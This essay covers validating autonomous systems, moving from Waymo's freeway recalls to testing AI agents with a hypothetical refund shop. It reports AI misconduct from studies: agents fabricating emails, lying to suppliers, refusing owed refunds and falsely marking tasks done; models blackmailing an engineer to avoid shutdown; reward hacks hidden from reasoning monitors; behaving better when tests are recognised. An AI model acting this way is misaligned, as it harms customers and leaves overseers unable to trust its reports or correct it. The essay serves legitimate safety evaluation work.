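Waymo opened its driverless service on freeways in November 2025. *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) reports that the company had tested the cars on closed courses and in simulation, and had driven employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year. The company knew roadworks would be a challenge. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) reports that a Waymo engineering director named construction and police activity among the things that can be different on freeways.

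In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better detector would help only if the software had failed to recognise the zone.

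Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June, and freeway service resumed from 25 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the cars under uncertainty. Waymo also changed its operations so staff could give more remote help.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic on another freeway. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its injury statistics,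 which in any case cover only ordinary streets.

Waymo was right to narrow its cars' operating domain when a failure came back after a repair. This reduced the danger at once, without anyone having to understand the cause first, and the cars could keep serving city streets. Passengers lost their faster routes, and a specification should count that kind of loss. Cities also have roadworks, so Waymo still needs evidence that its cars handle city roadworks better than freeway ones.

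A domain limit works only if the system can detect where the limit is. A car can find freeways on its map, but flooded streets are harder to identify. According to a recall letter from NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps earlier in 2026 as an interim remedy, and all affected cars had the change by 20 April. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo nevertheless paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

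Waymo's school bus repair raises similar doubts about software fixes. In December 2025 the company recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the regulator is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The count alone can't show whether the update failed, because the fleet may also have met more buses afterwards.

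On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for hand signals from police. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Waymo had already completed the update for hand signals but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

Before reviewing the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's July report lists the failures but not how many closures its cars handled correctly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. By the zero-failure formula used for the shuttle, it would take 2,995 closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters at most 1 in 1,000. Those closures would have to vary in signs, cones and lighting as real ones do.

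## Applying the methods to general-purpose models and agents

Engineers can measure how well a car handles road closures because they know what a closure is and what the car should do there. A general-purpose language model has no single outcome to validate because it may do tasks as different as correcting code and answering customers' letters. But if a company gives the model one job, it can state an outcome for that job, and most of the methods used for the hypothetical shuttle apply again.

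### One job at a time

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends testing the model together with its tools, memory, filters and other surrounding software. The same weakness can cause different harm in different systems. A model that makes things up may get a historical fact wrong in general use, invent a refund policy as a shop's chatbot, and pay out the wrong refund as an agent. A high rank on a public leaderboard therefore does not show that a system is fit for a particular job.

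*Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, quotes unnamed employees who say that Gemini 4 does well on benchmarks but less well in their own work. Google and other employees dispute this. A company considering the model would learn more from a trial on its own tasks.

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent is a language model that can read order records and send instructions to the payment system. A filter screens customers' messages for attempts at manipulation, and the payment system passes any refund above €200 to an employee. The shop buys access to the model, so it can change every part of the system except the model.

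For request i, let r_i be the refund due under the shop's policy and b_i the money that has reached the customer's account 24 hours later. The request is a failure if

$$e_i = b_i - r_i \neq 0$$

The shop wants 95% confidence that the agent fails on at most 1 in 1,000 requests, which takes 2,995 representative test requests without a failure. It has to check each error e_i separately, because overpaying one customer by €40 and wrongly refusing €40 to a second would cancel out in the total. Two employees should work out r_i independently before the agent sees the request. If they often disagree, the policy is unclear and the shop should clarify it first.

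| Situation | Refund due | Agent's report | Money received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kettle arrives broken | €40 | Refunded €40 | €40 | Pass |
| A kettle arrives broken | €40 | Refunded €40 | €0 | Fail: the agent never made the payment |
| The payment system pays but returns an error, and the agent tries again | €40 | Refunded €40 | €80 | Fail: the agent paid twice |
| A customer sends a forged receipt | €0 | Refused | €0 | Pass |
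| A lamp arrives broken and the customer is rude | €60 | Refused | €0 | Fail: the customer was entitled to the money |

The agent's report is the same in the first three rows, so a tester who read only the conversations would pass all three. Singapore AISI recommends checking the state the agent leaves behind and comparing what it did with what it claims to have done. The order of the steps matters only if the agent has to follow a fixed procedure. Testers should still read the logs, because an agent could pay the right amount after opening another customer's records.

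The test needs the same filters, memory and tools as in normal use, and a copy of the payment system in which no real money moves. It also has to be closed-loop, since customers who are refused often argue. Another language model can play the customers, but the shop should first compare that model's messages with those of real customers.

The number of simultaneous requests can also matter. Fortune (2026) describes a trial in which about 25 of its editors and reporters used Vendo, Andon Labs' purchasing agent, to get supplies for a conference. According to PureSource News, the agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but it lost track of several orders and marked items as procured when they were not. Andon Labs' chief executive said that the agent does well with one task but poorly with a hundred in parallel. This was a single event, but it is a good reason to test the refund agent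 with many requests at once.

An agent may also misbehave when a tool fails. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes how an agent from an official tutorial broke an explicit rule after a tool returned an unexpected response. The agent concealed this from the user, although its written reasoning had identified a permitted alternative. A single case can't establish a failure rate, but it suggests that the shop's testers should include tests where the payment system times out or returns nonsense.

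Such difficult cases belong in a separate set, so that they do not distort the failure rate estimated from the 2,995 ordinary requests.

Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set thresholds. Evaluators can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar system or human staff. They can also list failures that are unacceptable at any rate, then repair and retest until none remain. Testing alone is not enough for the second approach. If the shop never wants to send money to a stranger's account, 100 tests without such a payment only rule out rates above about 3%. The shop would do better to have the payment system refuse any account except the one that paid for the order.

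### A balance that leaves people out

A financial outcome can still be the wrong one to test for. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a Russian news article, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third. Andon Labs, which created the test, found that the model had fabricated confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for defective goods. In one published piece of reasoning, it decided to ignore a customer's claim because paying would lower the balance and the final score.

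The balance was a real result rather than the agent's own report, but it covered only one of the parties. The refund shop's rule also covers the customer's account, so it would have counted the refusal as a failure. For suppliers, the shop would need another rule, such as comparing every invoice with the goods delivered.

### Better scores without better behaviour

When a system fails such a test, the obvious remedy is to train it on similar cases. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compare several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. The test score here is the average rate of misconduct in three dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone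 for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the misconduct | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

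The models in the last two rows both scored 1%, but they differed on separate automated audits that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. On those audits, training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was near zero after training on such dilemmas, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained more broadly.

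Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour. One result supports this. Misconduct was 19% without the last step of preparing the data, in which a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The tests and audits are Anthropic's own and cover a limited list of failures, and the experiments mostly used its small and medium-sized models. The comparison still shows that training on cases like the test can make the test less informative, even when nobody intends to cheat.

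A monitor can lose its value in a similar way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way they did not want, such as writing code that only fools the tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But a model under pressure to write innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing, which is the obfuscation risk in the paper's title.

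*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

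If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A developer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. Both were small runs outside production, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

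Written reasoning can mislead even without such a penalty. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British government test in which one OpenAI model checked another's activity logs. It missed 19% of the logs with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of logs or explain the result, so this could be an unusual case. For the refund agent, evaluators should use the payment records to determine whether a request failed, and the reasoning can help them find out why.

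### Models that aim to please the grader

The third study examines what a model has learned to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's work. One model may learn to do what its developers want, while another may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so more tests under that condition cannot distinguish them. Similarly, detectors that relied on human shapes behaved the same as those that relied on painted stripes when every image contained both.

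*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for reward-seeking that changes what a model believes. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task. Both copies then face a task that they can complete only by breaking a promise. The researchers call the model reward-seeking if a copy's behaviour follows its belief about the grader.

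They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and left out safety training:

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version that kept its promise 91% of the time would look honest in an ordinary test, but comparing it with the other copy shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

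The o3 versions in the study had no safety training, so these results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. But the study identifies a possible cause of failures that a test score cannot reveal. Developers of a refund agent could easily create this cause by training the agent with a grader that reads only its messages, since that grader would give full marks to an agent that writes "refunded" without issuing the refund.

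### Keeping the measure out of training

Developers should therefore keep the measures they use for final validation out of training. In the refund example, the shop could give the developers half of 6,000 past requests and have a separate team keep the rest, much as the shuttle's testers hid some of the failures they had found. The team would describe the types of failure without sharing the cases, and it would replace any case that had helped to improve the agent. The same separation is needed if the developers only edit the agent's written instructions, because they can fit those to a test too.

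A published test may also leak into the next model's training text. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its dilemmas.

The rule forbids developers from using some of the best information about failures. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the failing cases when the problem is narrow, such as one trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. If the refund agent always misreads dates in one format, the developers should train on that format. They need a separate measure when a failure may be one symptom of a wider problem, as with blackmail.

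thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' findings to repair the environments in which models train. This seems a reasonable compromise, because removing an opportunity to cheat is different from penalising a model for mentioning it. It still creates some indirect pressure if the staff keep making changes until the monitor stops raising alarms.

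### When a model recognises a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested. Exame reports that a November 2026 OpenAI study measured how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A model that says it suspects a test may not act on that suspicion, and a model may have suspicions that it does not write down. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result will overstate how well it behaves in use. Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of the 2,995 test requests and never makes a mistake in those. Only the other 599 requests are then evidence about normal use, and they support a limit of about 1 failure in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000.

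More realistic tests help, which is one reason to copy the shop's real tools and messages. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training partly because a model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They also found models that reasoned toward the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

A better option for the shop is to test the agent on real requests. For the first few months, an employee could approve each refund the agent prepares before the money is sent. Later, the shop could delay payments by a day and check a random sample. The agent could not tell which requests would be checked, though it might still behave better if it knew that someone checks its work. This method works because refunds are small and the shop can correct mistakes, but it would not work for an agent whose first serious mistake was irreversible.

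### Can anyone write the specification?

People disagree about how far these methods apply to more autonomous AI. Joshua Achiam, while he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, urged people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI to write detailed specifications of how it should behave, perhaps 300 pages long. Current practice gives this some support, since AI companies already write long documents on how their models should respond to medical questions, requests for weapons and much else, and these documents grow as the models become more capable.

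Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who previously worked at an engineering research firm, replied that such a specification would not work for an autonomous AI as it does for a bridge. A bridge's designer knows exactly how the bridge should behave under a given load, but Byrnes asks what a specification would contain for an AI that founds and runs innovative companies. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written down how to run a modern cloud computing business, because such businesses did not exist. The AI would be valuable because it could work out things its makers had not.

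This is a good argument against specifying what an AI should do in every situation, but it is weaker against an outcome specification, which can leave the means open. The specification for the invented refund shop covers where the money should end up, not how the agent should talk to customers. Byrnes anticipates a similar reply, that the specification could list only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. He answers that nobody knows how to engineer that either. He seems right about broad prohibitions, because a court can take years to decide whether a new kind of business breaks the law. Narrow prohibitions are easier to engineer. For example, a bank can refuse any payment above a limit unless a person has signed it, whatever the AI is trying to do.

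Byrnes's second argument is that developers can't fully test highly capable AI before it has to work, and he compares it to instruments that some of his former colleagues built for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test for heat and radiation on Earth, but the instruments had to work the first time they met the real conditions. Byrnes expects the same of highly capable AI. Developers can test it safely while it has little power, but they most need to know how it behaves once it can gain power that people cannot take back.

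Gradual progress in AI helps developers correct mistakes along the way, but it is not enough on its own because nobody knows how many dangerous failures would first appear in a mild form. Byrnes compares relying on it to testing whether a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere by setting off weapons of slowly increasing size, where each harmless explosion leaves the next one uncertain. The comparison is fair for failures that appear suddenly and cannot be undone, but less so for those that start mild, as blackmail did in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas.

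Another critic suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate. Byrnes accepts that language models could reach this but distinguishes it from robustness. A car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail most of the time in cold rain. As with the shuttle, a success rate holds only for a particular operating domain. The refund shop can keep its agent within such a domain, but a company selling a fully autonomous AI businessman has a strong commercial reason not to restrict its product this way.

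Byrnes still regards engineering rigour as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how to do this and thinks nobody is close.

In Anthropic's experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The documents did not discuss the test's dilemmas, so a written description of character can influence behaviour in situations it does not mention. This gives Achiam's proposal some support that Byrnes's bridge comparison leaves out. But 19% is far higher than an engineer would accept, and even a lower rate would be measured on a finite set of tests.

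### Align the model or engineer around it

Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour external checks over efforts to make models trustworthy, go further than Byrnes. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and want developers to stop trying. They arrange AI systems on a scale, from those in which AI only handles perception to those in which it does everything. When a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify its hazards and work out from them how much assurance it needs. General-purpose agents, which do any work a person can do at a computer, are at the far end of the scale. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for such agents.

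The word "intractable" is too strong if it means that training cannot improve a model's behaviour. The advice data reduced misconduct in Anthropic's dilemmas from 22% to about 1% and also improved results on separate audits. The word is much more defensible as a claim about assurance. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Claude would act harmfully in situations their tests do not cover.

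Stopping work on alignment would also weaken the systems that Bloomfield and Rushby want to build. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in one of every 100 tasks and an external check catches 90% of these attempts. A harmful action then gets through in one of every 1,000 tasks. If better training makes the attempts ten times rarer, this falls to one in 10,000, provided that the check still catches the same share. The model's character matters less for the refund agent, where payment records make a strong check possible, than for an agent that does open-ended research, where the checks are weaker.

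In the same paper, from October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby call threats from artificial general intelligence "remote" because they consider current technology a long way from real intelligence, and they prefer to focus on systems only slightly more capable than those of the time. Later developments have weakened their reason. OpenAI's chief scientist has since reported groundbreaking results by the company's models on open mathematical problems. In its October 2026 report, Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although AI was taking over some parts of the work. According to thezvi, Google also could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including one for evading human oversight.

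These findings make it unwise to plan as if AGI were "remote", though they do not give a date for it. The advice to build external checks holds either way, and it becomes more urgent if such systems may arrive soon.

### Repeated detection and correction

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a way to develop advanced AI without solving alignment first. Bowman thought models that could automate much of AI research were plausibly only a couple of years away, too soon for a deep understanding of alignment. He therefore proposes that developers train a model as well as they can, then examine it with many largely independent methods, such as behavioural tests and analysis of its internal workings. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat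 the process if necessary.

Anthropic's work on blackmail followed this pattern. Audits found the problem, and the researchers traced it mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They then changed the training and checked the new models on other tests.

How much a clean result proves depends on how hard alignment is. Let g be the probability that one attempt produces a well-aligned model, and m the probability that all the methods miss a badly aligned one. If well-aligned models always pass and the developers repeat the process until a model passes, then

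$$P(\text{badly aligned} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{(1-g)\,m}{g + (1-g)\,m}$$

Suppose there are six methods and each misses half of the badly aligned models. If they miss them independently, the chance m that a badly aligned model passes all six is 1 in 64. If the prior probability g that a model is well aligned is 0.5, a model that passes has a 1.5% chance of being badly aligned. With g = 0.01 and the same tests, the chance is 61%. Bowman acknowledges that the risk depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

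The independence of the methods matters just as much. If a tenth of the badly aligned models recognise and behave well in every test, m is at least 0.1. The chance of a bad model passing then rises from 1.5% to at least 9% with g = 0.5. Analysing a model's internal workings could help, because it does not rely only on the model's behaviour.

The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. Developers learn from failures, which should increase g, but some changes may only teach the model to pass, which increases m, as Google's accidental penalty did for silent hacks. Bowman himself describes this selection pressure. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of every method could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three might run into trouble after a handful of attempts. Nobody has measured either number for a real set of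 methods.

Developers can get some evidence of whether their checks work by having a separate team try to build a misaligned model that passes all of them. The shuttle's testers similarly planted faults in the planner to test their search. If such a model passes, the checks need improvement. Bowman regards the team's failure to build one as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

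Bowman limits the proposal to early systems at about the level of human experts. He expects its assumptions to start to fail for systems that reason much better than people, since these might get around the checks in ways no human team would think of. He hopes that by then earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. The safety of the later systems would then depend partly on how well developers had validated the earlier ones.
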